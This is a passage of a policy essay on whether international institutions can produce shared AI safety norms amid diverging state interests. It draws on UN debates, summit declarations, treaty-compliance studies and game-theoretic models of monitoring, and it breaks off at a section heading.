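# Can international institutions produce shared AI safety norms when their members' interests diverge?

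## The states, the bodies and the disagreement

International AI governance is the effort by governments to agree on rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. AI safety is the part that deals with serious harm from advanced systems. A criminal might use a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, a faulty system might bring down a hospital network, or a system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and cannot stop. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all the companies that build them are American or Chinese, but their products reach most of the world, so governments elsewhere are affected by safety decisions they had no part in making.

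On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The German daily Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The two governments are competing to lead in AI, and analysts at Chatham House, a research institute in London, think this contest has stalled talks on global AI governance. Chatham House puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and projected Chinese AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion.

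### Rules, organisations and norms

When two aircraft approach head-on, each turns right. Pilots from any two countries do this because of the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and the detailed rules that governments have since attached to it. An international institution is a lasting set of rules and procedures among states, such as this one. The term "international organisation" is narrower and means a body that states set up, with members, meetings and usually its own staff. In aviation, this is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal. Its permanent staff, the secretariat, keep the work going between members' meetings, for instance by drafting amendments and collecting safety data.

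An institution can exist without an organisation. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has no headquarters or permanent staff, yet its leaders have met for half a century and expect one another to follow up on what they agreed. Scholars do not always distinguish the two terms. The literature review *International AI Institutions* uses both "institution" and "organisation" for formal organisations such as the World Health Organization, small offices that support a single treaty, and informal groups such as the G7. The distinction matters for AI because a government can reject a new organisation and still accept a rule.

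Institutional capacity is the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and access to information that a body has. ICAO, for example, has auditors who can examine how well a national authority supervises its airlines. Public bodies that deal with AI have much less capacity. According to Chatham House, the EU set aside about €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI law. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. The two sums are for different things, but they give an idea of who can afford the engineers and the computers.

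"Norm" is the most ambiguous of these words, because diplomats use it for a text, for a common practice and for a rule that governments keep even when they would gain by breaking it. The Global Digital Compact of 2024 is a text. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance", and it shows that governments could agree on wording. A common practice may not come from any text. If every leading AI company tests its models for dangerous biological knowledge because its own lawyers insist, the practice is common but nobody has given anything up. An aviation authority follows the third kind of norm when it grounds its own national airline over a fault that foreign investigators found. Some rules require no such sacrifice, such as the rule that pilots turn right to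 avoid a head-on collision. Many AI safety rules would require one, since a company that holds back a model for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. A shared norm in the full sense is a standard of conduct that states both accept in words and follow in practice, even when they would gain by breaking it.

### What governments want

Political agreement means that what governments want overlaps enough for them to accept the same rule. The Security Council debate of 24 September 2025, where ministers from most regions spoke, is a good place to look for it. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is a machine-made transcript of the debate and contains some errors. Speeches commit governments to little, so their conduct since then and the judgement of outside analysts are also relevant.

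The American position was the bluntest. Kratsios told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that heavy regulation stifles innovation and raises the danger that someone will use AI for tyranny, and he described "so-called existential risk" as one of several ideological fixations. A month later, in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive" and that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026.

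This position is recent. In March 2024 the United States and 54 co-sponsors brought the General Assembly a resolution meant to set out what American diplomats called "a shared approach to AI systems" in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. *AI on the Agenda*, from the Washington-based Stimson Center, also noted the change of tone in 2025.

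The rejection also does not cover all international work on AI. The Greek outlet Infocom reported that, the day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the White House would lead work on an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. At home, the administration has relied on an agreement with technology executives that The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation.

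Washington mainly wants other countries to buy American technology. In New Delhi Kratsios offered them export finance, technical volunteers through the Peace Corps, and an initiative on industry-led standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said that America did not wish to impose global standards. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that the executive order behind the export programme aims at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. The two positions are consistent if Washington objects only to who sets common standards and how they spread, and it seems content for them to spread through sales.

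China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, asked for nearly the opposite. He told the Council that the UN should play the central role in global AI governance and that standards should rest on broad consensus. He wanted AI to remain under human control and warned against an arms race. But much of his speech was about access. He objected to "high fences around a small yard", American officials' phrase for their controls on technology exports, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes. China had by then proposed the body that became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

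Ma did not mention the limits of this support. Chatham House believes Beijing cannot accept verification (checking by others that a state or company is keeping a commitment) if it gives outsiders access to training processes or to model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Neither of the two UN bodies that Ma welcomed has the power to demand such access, so his welcome is weak evidence of how China would treat a body with that power.

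The European Union has gone furthest in domestic law. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that sell AI in Europe, and a voluntary Code of Practice shows makers of general-purpose models how to comply. Several member governments want something wider. Denmark's delegate told the Council that her country supported "a cohesive global framework for AI governance", and the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called the UN the legitimate and inclusive forum for building consensus, as Infocom reported. Neither spoke for the whole bloc. Chatham House's analysts think European policy is retreating from safety towards competitiveness because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash, and they find that few countries have copied the AI Act. President Macron has since proposed a stronger measure, arguing in a message to the Barbados summit that accepting the principles of his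 Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition of market access. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The British government mainly offers expertise. Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy told the Council about the UK's AI Security Institute. Despite its name, it is an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. He also mentioned the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts with a secretariat in Britain. Lammy wanted safeguards on military AI under international law, but he did not ask for a new regulator, and he called the way forward "resilience". Chatham House adds that the government promised to regulate AI but has instead concentrated on attracting American investment.

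"Middle powers" loosely refers to countries such as South Korea, India, Canada and Japan, which have money or technical talent but do not lead in frontier AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who chaired the debate, wanted states to compete for national interest while cooperating for humanity. George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, set out a similar mixture for India, calling for standards that address risks and build trust while also promoting innovation and making the benefits accessible to all. Chatham House argues that worry about losing access to frontier technology has made these countries less keen on strict governance. That may be true of what they will sign, but it is harder to reconcile with Lee's statement that if AI did bring humanity down, the likely cause would be a failure to establish common global norms.

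Most developing countries put access to AI first. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Council that Africa has 18% of the world's population but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Guterres has proposed a fund for AI training and infrastructure with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Barbados declaration named no donors, Berliner Zeitung reported. Some of these governments also want strict safety rules. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework and independent audits of AI systems. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November 2026 that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to switch off the AI it buys. A country that only uses AI has reason to want such rules because it bears part of the risk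 but little of the cost of compliance.

### The bodies

Governments also disagree about where to hold talks. Russia's delegate doubted that the Security Council should discuss AI in general, and complained that Western states had too many of its 15 seats. The result so far is several overlapping bodies.

Guterres said the UN's own work rests on policy, science and capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance covers policy, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) covers science. Outside the UN, governments agreed at Seoul in 2024 to link their AI safety institutes in an international network (the Network), which they have since renamed. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich economies, has AI principles, and the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate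 from the EU, drew up a convention on AI. WAICO and the US–China dialogue are the most recent of these efforts.

| Body | Members | Staff | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts; three-year term from February 2026 | Support from the UN Secretariat | None; it assesses evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Support from the UN Secretariat | None |
| The Network | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, but not China | No large staff of its own; the institutes do the work | None |
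| OECD AI principles | OECD members and other governments that adhere | The OECD's secretariat in Paris | None; a recommendation |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven governments and the EU | No permanent staff; the OECD runs the reporting by companies | None; a voluntary code |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to European and other states; signatories include the EU, the UK and the US | The Council of Europe's secretariat in Strasbourg | Legal duties for parties that ratify |
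| WAICO | 29 founding states | China proposed a headquarters in Shanghai | No reported power over AI developers |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | None of its own | None |

Only the Council of Europe convention creates legal duties specific to AI, and those duties are weaker than they appear. The convention excludes national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, so a country could ratify it without changing much for a company that trains frontier models.

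*International AI Institutions* sorts possible AI bodies by function into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and sharing benefits. Most of the bodies in the table do one of the first three. The US–China incident channel is a small start on emergency response, and China has presented its proposals largely as a way to share benefits. No international body yet enforces limits on frontier AI.

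Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, answered Kratsios's objection in 2025, Infocom reported. He said that Washington had misread the UN's role, which is to provide a place to cooperate while regulation stays with sovereign states. He was right about the Panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can give orders. The independent oversight that Guterres asked for in Barbados could come closer to what Kratsios rejected, depending on who oversees and what they may inspect.

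Scholars of international relations disagree about whether any such body can produce a shared norm. Some think institutions reflect their members' interests, especially those of the strongest. Others think institutions help states reach goals they already share but cannot reach alone. A third school thinks that years of meetings, shared evidence and argument can change what governments want.

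## Deciding what would count as a shared norm

Scholars can disagree about whether a treaty worked because some count the governments that signed it and others look for changes in conduct. Anyone judging an international AI institution should therefore decide beforehand what evidence to accept. A useful test has four levels: common wording, matching domestic rules, matching practice, and practice that continues even when it goes against a government's interests.

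### Four levels of evidence

Suppose governments want developers to test every frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. They have common wording once they accept the same sentence calling for these tests. The text and the official list of adherents are enough to confirm this, but qualifying phrases need attention because a government that promises tests "where appropriate" is still largely free to decide when to require them.

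Domestic rules match when each government has turned the sentence into a law, a regulation or a condition of public contracts, and has given an agency the authority and money to apply it. But a bill that ministers drafted before a summit is poor evidence that the summit influenced it.

Practice is harder to observe, since someone has to examine what companies and regulators do. In the 1920s, the Washington Naval Treaty set common limits for the naval powers. It let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites these cases as evidence that governments broke the treaty deliberately.

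A firm commitment to a rule looks the same as a weak one until somebody could gain by breaking the rule. At that point, a firmly committed company might finish its tests even though a rival has just launched, or a regulator might hold back the country's leading developer. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states belonged to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines for more than a decade. They left it in 2025 and 2026, after deciding they might need mines against Russia.

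| Level | What would show it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Common wording | The official text and list of adherents | Vague terms and escape clauses |
| Matching domestic rules | Laws, regulations, budgets and their dates | Rules already on the way before the agreement |
| Matching practice | Test reports and inspections, preferably by outsiders | Self-reporting; habits that companies had anyway |
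| Costly practice | A case where a state or company accepted a loss to keep the rule | A period in which nobody had reason to break it |

States can reach these levels out of order. For example, companies may adopt a practice years before any law requires it. But a norm is fully shared only when states meet the conditions at both ends of the table, which means they use common terms and are willing to make sacrifices to follow the norm.

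### Depth and the selection effect

The four levels describe conduct but don't show whether the agreement caused it. A body can claim credit only for conduct that would have been different without the agreement. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The selection effect is the error of crediting an agreement with conduct that its signatories had already chosen.

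Their article was a reply to scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. These scholars blamed most breaches on unclear texts, weak administrations or events outside a government's control, and they recommended advice and technical help over sanctions. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding about compliance but doubted what it meant. They imagined a school board member who favours cuts to music teaching. She compares fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, with fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and finds about the same number of mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may simply have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating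 a treaty they expect to break.

A simple model shows why more demanding treaties need more enforcement. Two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. Each would do best by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat that the cheated side will raise its tariff again for a time. With the values used in the model, a 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore agree only to small cuts, which they will comply with very well.

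Several arms control agreements also required little reduction in weapons. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. In environmental policy, most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it. In trade, by contrast, governments made larger concessions in the 1990s while giving the World Trade Organization stronger means of authorising retaliation.

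One counterexample is the START treaty, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair because the Soviet political system that would have built those weapons had disappeared. They may be right, but judging a treaty's depth always requires guessing what would have happened without it, and a determined sceptic can adjust that guess until any agreement looks shallow.

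### Thirty states and a testing treaty

States can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no effect on what they do. In an invented example, thirty states negotiate a treaty on testing frontier models. Twenty of them would require tests anyway, and only those twenty sign. A year later, an inspector finds that all twenty signatories test and none of the other ten do. Compliance is perfect and the gap between members and non-members is as large as it could be, but the treaty has had no effect because the same twenty states would have tested without it.

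Now suppose only twelve would have tested anyway. Eight more sign because they want to be seen as responsible or because the twelve offer them technical help, and they begin testing as a result. The inspector finds the same twenty and the same ten, but the treaty has led eight of the twenty to test.

The treaty's effect can also depend on the year. Suppose that without the treaty, all twenty states would require testing in normal times, but six would drop the requirement when a foreign competitor launches a model early. If the treaty stops those six from dropping it, the treaty adds six states in the year of the launch and has no effect in quiet years.

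| Case | Would test without the treaty | Test with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only states that already wanted tests sign | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Eight signatories change course | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| A competitor's launch tempts six signatories | 14 | 20 | 6 |

The inspector can fill in the column headed "Test with it". Estimating how many states would have tested anyway requires other evidence, such as what governments were doing several years before they signed or how similar governments behaved outside the treaty.

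### The dispute over the IMF's rule

Two studies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to estimate that missing number with real data. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, a government promises to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary international payments, such as a bill for imports. Members can delay making this promise indefinitely, but they cannot withdraw it later. These rules help researchers because at any time some members had made the promise and others had not, and governments that had made it sometimes faced crises in which breaking it was tempting.

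Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly records for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate the probability that a government would restrict payments. The estimates accounted for the country's growth, balance of payments, swings in trade prices, reserves, use of IMF loans and time since its last restriction. The probability was 0.87 for a country that had not accepted Article VIII and 0.69 for an otherwise identical country that had. The difference was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a government had lifted its last restrictions, and it was practically gone after six. Simmons concluded that the commitment mattered most in the fragile early years, when a government had to convince investors that it would not relapse.

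Simmons's model controlled for measurable conditions but, as she acknowledged, did not correct for the fact that governments choose whether to sign. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data with this problem in mind. In the raw data, governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. Simmons's controls had already removed much of this gap. Von Stein suspected that some of the rest came from factors no dataset records, such as how firmly a country's leaders believe in open markets.

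The IMF's procedure gave her reason to think so. Its staff usually encouraged a government to lift its restrictions before urging it to accept Article VIII. Von Stein found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. Much of the change that an observer might credit to signing therefore happened beforehand.

To separate the two, she estimated three equations together: which governments sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories do. This allows for a correlation between governments' unmeasured reasons for signing and for restricting payments. Among signatories that correlation was strongly negative, so the unmeasured factors that made governments more likely to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict. She then calculated how an average non-signatory would have behaved had it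 signed. In the first year after a government had lifted its restrictions, the commitment reduced the probability of new ones by 13 percentage points. From the second year on it had almost no effect, although the standard method gave a reduction of 23 points for the second year. Selection explained between 31 and 95% of the standard estimate, depending on the year.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection is a real problem but rejected her conclusion. They objected that her method rests on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. They also pointed out that a treaty can both admit the governments most likely to comply and then hold them to their promise. The second point is logically sound, but the size of Article VIII's effect remains disputed. Both sides accept that simply comparing signatories with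 non-signatories exaggerates it.

Von Stein still thought the IMF had influence, largely through promoting the conditions under which governments became willing to sign and keeping out those that were not ready. An AI body could work the same way. If a government sets up a testing programme to qualify for membership, a study that begins on the day of signature will miss the body's main effect.

### How norms spread

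These studies treat a government's aims as mostly settled when it signs. In their 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how those aims can change. A norm begins with people who campaign for it, such as Henry Dunant, whose appeal after the battle of Solferino led to the Red Cross and to rules protecting the wounded. The campaigners look for governments willing to go first. If enough governments follow, the norm reaches a tipping point and enters what Finnemore and Sikkink called a cascade, in which others adopt it quickly because they want to be counted among respectable states. In the final stage, officials and professionals follow the rule out of habit and hardly discuss it.

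"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" suggests that a norm cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. The early adopters also have to include some critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For landmines, Britain and France were critical because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. More than 160 states joined the landmine convention even though the United States, Russia and China never did, and the ban still protects people living in the states that joined.

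For frontier AI, it matters more which states take part. If the United States and China both stay out, a rule on testing before release would reach most of the leading developers' models only when they are sold abroad. Finnemore and Sikkink's account would then predict, at most, a cascade in what governments say. Governments without a frontier developer could easily adopt the norm's language and gain some standing from it, while the leading developers' testing practices stayed the same.

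Simmons found some statistical support for the idea that governments copy each other. When the share of a region's countries that had accepted Article VIII rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the remaining countries accepted it rose by about 31%. She explained this by competition for international business, since investors could take their money to a neighbour with more reliable rules. The same pressure also encouraged violations, and governments that had accepted Article VIII were much more likely to break it when others in their region were doing so. Similarly, a government that sees its rivals skip AI safety tests may skip them too.

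### Four summit declarations

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments issued declarations at four AI summits. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the first summit, lists 28 states and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The United States and China were among the original 28, and every country that attended agreed to the text. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and they said that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. They also said that their own approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. The hosts called this a landmark agreement and a shared consensus in the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

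The consensus narrowed as soon as the talk turned to practice. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the next day on how governments and companies might work together on tests, lists only ten states and the EU. China, India and Brazil are not among them. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part.

Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, and Britain commissioned the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. But several domestic rules that might look like results of Bletchley predated it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and President Biden signed his order requiring the largest developers to report their safety tests two days before the summit opened. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but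 the United States remained a signatory to the declaration.

At Seoul in May 2024, the same ten states and the EU signed a leaders' declaration that put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals, and they agreed to link their institutes in the Network. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU signed a separate statement, the most specific of the summit texts. They agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without mitigation, and to take proposals to the next summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign, and the statement does not explain why. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments.

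About 60 governments, including China and India, endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security.

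The AI policy commentator Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the British approach failed once more governments began to care about AI and stopped following Britain's focus on safety, and that the French hosts eventually dropped the subject entirely. This slightly overstates the change, since the Paris statement kept the words "safe" and "secure" and praised the two earlier summits. But it contained no warning of catastrophic harm and no thresholds. Days later, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own institute.

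More than 80 countries signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, this time including the United States, China and Britain. It endorsed secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and described its initiatives as voluntary. Kratsios could therefore reject global AI governance while in New Delhi, in the same week that his government signed the declaration.

| Summit | Governments | Notable absences | Language on frontier risks |
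|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 states and the EU; New Zealand later | None among those attending | Catastrophic harm; developers' responsibility to test |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders: 10 states and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | China | Severe risks; a plan to work on thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | United States, Britain | General references to safety; no thresholds |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 | No leading AI power | Secure and trustworthy AI; voluntary initiatives |

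### Counting signatures

A rising number of signatories, the usual measure of such summits' success, does not show that a norm is spreading, because a text that asks for less is easier to sign. The total roughly tripled in a little over two years, but the New Delhi signatories adopted much less than the 28 at Bletchley. New Delhi's total also passed a third of the UN's 193 members, the share that Finnemore and Sikkink associated with a norm cascade, but they meant states that adopt a norm. The American refusal to sign in Paris and decision to sign in New Delhi make more sense as judgements about how much each text might constrain American policy than as signs of a growing commitment to safety.

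The signatories of all four declarations agreed on common wording. Some have matching domestic rules or institutes that test models, though the dates suggest that several would have had them anyway. None of the texts required a government to stop or delay a model. A signatory could allow every release its companies wanted and still comply, so compliance would not show that any signatory was ready to accept a loss.

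A defender of the summits can reply that strong rules often begin as weak declarations. The ozone agreements are the best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments added limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and from 1990 they tightened those limits into a phase-out. Downs and colleagues may have been right that the early cuts required little of anyone, but the procedure for tightening them was in place when governments were ready to go further.

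Leicht doubts that AI diplomacy can develop in this way because, as a technology becomes more important, heads of government take over from technical officials and reopen compromises made when the stakes seemed lower. In Leicht's account, the EU's AI Act almost failed this way after generative AI became a matter of high politics. Leicht grants that temporary treaties have sometimes led to broader institutions, and recommends that experts prepare narrow proposals for when a crisis makes governments willing to act.

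The reply is strongest where later meetings require more of the same governments than earlier ones did, as happened in the ozone talks. The record on AI is mixed. The small group that discussed testing at Bletchley went on to create the Network, so a vague intention became regular technical work. But the thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul were due in Paris, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contained them.

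## Identifying the kind of disagreement

The ministers who promised safety thresholds at Seoul could have missed their deadline for several reasons. They may all have wanted a common threshold but preferred different ones. They may have agreed on one but expected rivals to ignore it. Some may have wanted no threshold at all. Diplomats would call any of these diverging interests, but an international body can do far more about a disagreement over a rule's details than about a government that does not want the rule.

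Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps tell such problems apart. In the tables below, states A and B choose at the same time. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's, and a higher number is better for that state.

### Five kinds of problem

In a coordination problem, states only need to make the same choice, as when two AI safety institutes want to read each other's test reports and could use either of two equally good formats.

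| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both institutes use the same format, neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. An international body can solve this problem by announcing a format. It needs no inspectors, because an institute that uses a different format mostly inconveniences itself.

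The problem is harder if both institutes have already built their programmes around different test methods. They would still rather share a method than work separately, but each gains more if the other switches.

| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's method | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's method | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, calls this a mixed-motive coordination game and uses it to explain why power matters more to the origin of social rules than most economists think. The political scientist Stephen Krasner had made a similar point about states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He found that governments negotiating over communications disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to choose, where any change that helped one state would hurt another. Other scholars had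 seen international institutions mainly as a way to overcome distrust when everyone could gain. Krasner found that relative power explained the results of the negotiations. Governments made common rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where no state could resolve the dispute alone, and changed those rules as power shifted. They made none for observing the earth by satellite, where power was very unequal and they did not agree on basic principles. An AI body could likewise give countries a place to settle on a test method, but the chosen method would probably come from a country that the others cannot ignore.

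The stag hunt is a problem of trust. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, while either can catch a hare alone. In the AI version, two governments can each hold back a dangerous kind of research or race ahead with it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

States A and B both do best if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone does worst. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 5p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one half. An institution can succeed without threats, by giving each government good evidence of what the other is doing.

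In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other will cooperate. Testing AI systems before release may create the same incentives.

| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A skips tests | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get more by skipping tests, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The payoff from cheating while the other cooperates is called the temptation, T, which is 5 here. Mutual cooperation gives each side R, which is 3, and mutual defection gives each side P, which is 1. An international body can help by catching cheats and organising a response that makes cheating unattractive.

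Deadlock is a conflict in which at least one state prefers no agreement to any agreement the others would accept. Both states in this table have that preference, perhaps because they think the tests delay useful products and prevent little harm.

| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| A skips tests | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, both states skip tests, as they do in a prisoner's dilemma, but they prefer that result to both testing. An outsider who sees only their conduct could not tell the two situations apart.

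### What monitoring adds

Two states that deal with each other for years can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. The threat matters more to a government with a higher discount factor, d, which is the value it puts on a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 10 next period is worth 9 now. A leader who expects to lose office soon will have a lower d.

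Suppose both states promise to test, and each will stop testing for good if it catches the other cheating. A breach takes L periods to discover. A state that keeps its promise receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives T until the other finds out and P from then on:

T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + d^L × P/(1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + d^L × P. Rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

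d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5.

| Periods before discovery (L) | Lowest d that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

A government with a d of 0.8 would keep its promise if cheating took three periods to discover, because 0.8³ is 0.51, but would cheat if discovery took four, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41. An inspectorate that cut this delay from four periods to three would therefore secure cooperation without changing what either government wants.

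Monitoring cannot produce cooperation in a deadlock, because the threat to end cooperation does not deter a government that would rather not cooperate. In a deadlock, P is larger than R, so T − R is larger than T − P and the right-hand side is more than 1. With the numbers in the deadlock table, it is (5 − 1)/(5 − 3), or 2. Since d is always below 1, d^L cannot be that large, even if discovery is immediate.

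The terms of the agreement also affect how patient states must be to cooperate. If A gets only 2 from mutual testing, the right-hand side rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for A, and with a delay of two periods A's d must be at least 0.87. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived an equivalent condition for continuous time and pointed out that the state that gets the worse deal has more reason to break it.

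Detecting cheating quickly matters much more when the temptation to cheat is larger. A government that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's would keep the original agreement even if cheating took six years to discover. If the temptation were 50 instead of 5, it would keep the agreement only if cheating were discovered within about five months.

The formula also assumes that the cheated state can still respond after it learns of the breach. A state that secretly built a system with decisive military value might no longer have to fear retaliation. Fearon noted that conditional retaliation can fail in this way when a state's current conduct changes future bargaining power.

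### Why a long future can delay agreement

Patience helps states enforce an agreement, but Fearon showed that it can also keep them from reaching one. In his model, two states must first choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each can wait for the other to give in, but both are worse off until they agree. A patient state holds out longer because it expects to benefit from its preferred deal for a long time and loses little by waiting.

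In one of Fearon's examples, each state's gain over having no agreement is 20% larger under its preferred deal than under the other, and each discounts the future by 10% a year. In the model's slowest equilibrium, the two agree within a year about 63% of the time. If they discount by 5% instead, the same equation gives 39%, and the average wait doubles from one year to two.

Trade talks fit this account. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community argued over farm subsidies past several such deadlines. Fearon thinks they bargained so hard because they expected the resulting rules to last. A permanent AI institution could therefore be harder to negotiate than a two-year trial, though easier to enforce.

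In talks among many states, a state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it. When Britain slowed the negotiations on the European single market in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to make their own arrangement. But this threat works poorly against a state the others need, such as the United States or China in an agreement on frontier AI.

Fearon also objected to sorting issues into types of games. He argued that almost every negotiation involves both choosing among possible deals and later enforcing the one chosen. The objection is sound, so a label such as "prisoner's dilemma" should refer to the obstacle most likely to stop an agreement at present. Another obstacle may appear once governments have dealt with that one.

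### Six AI questions

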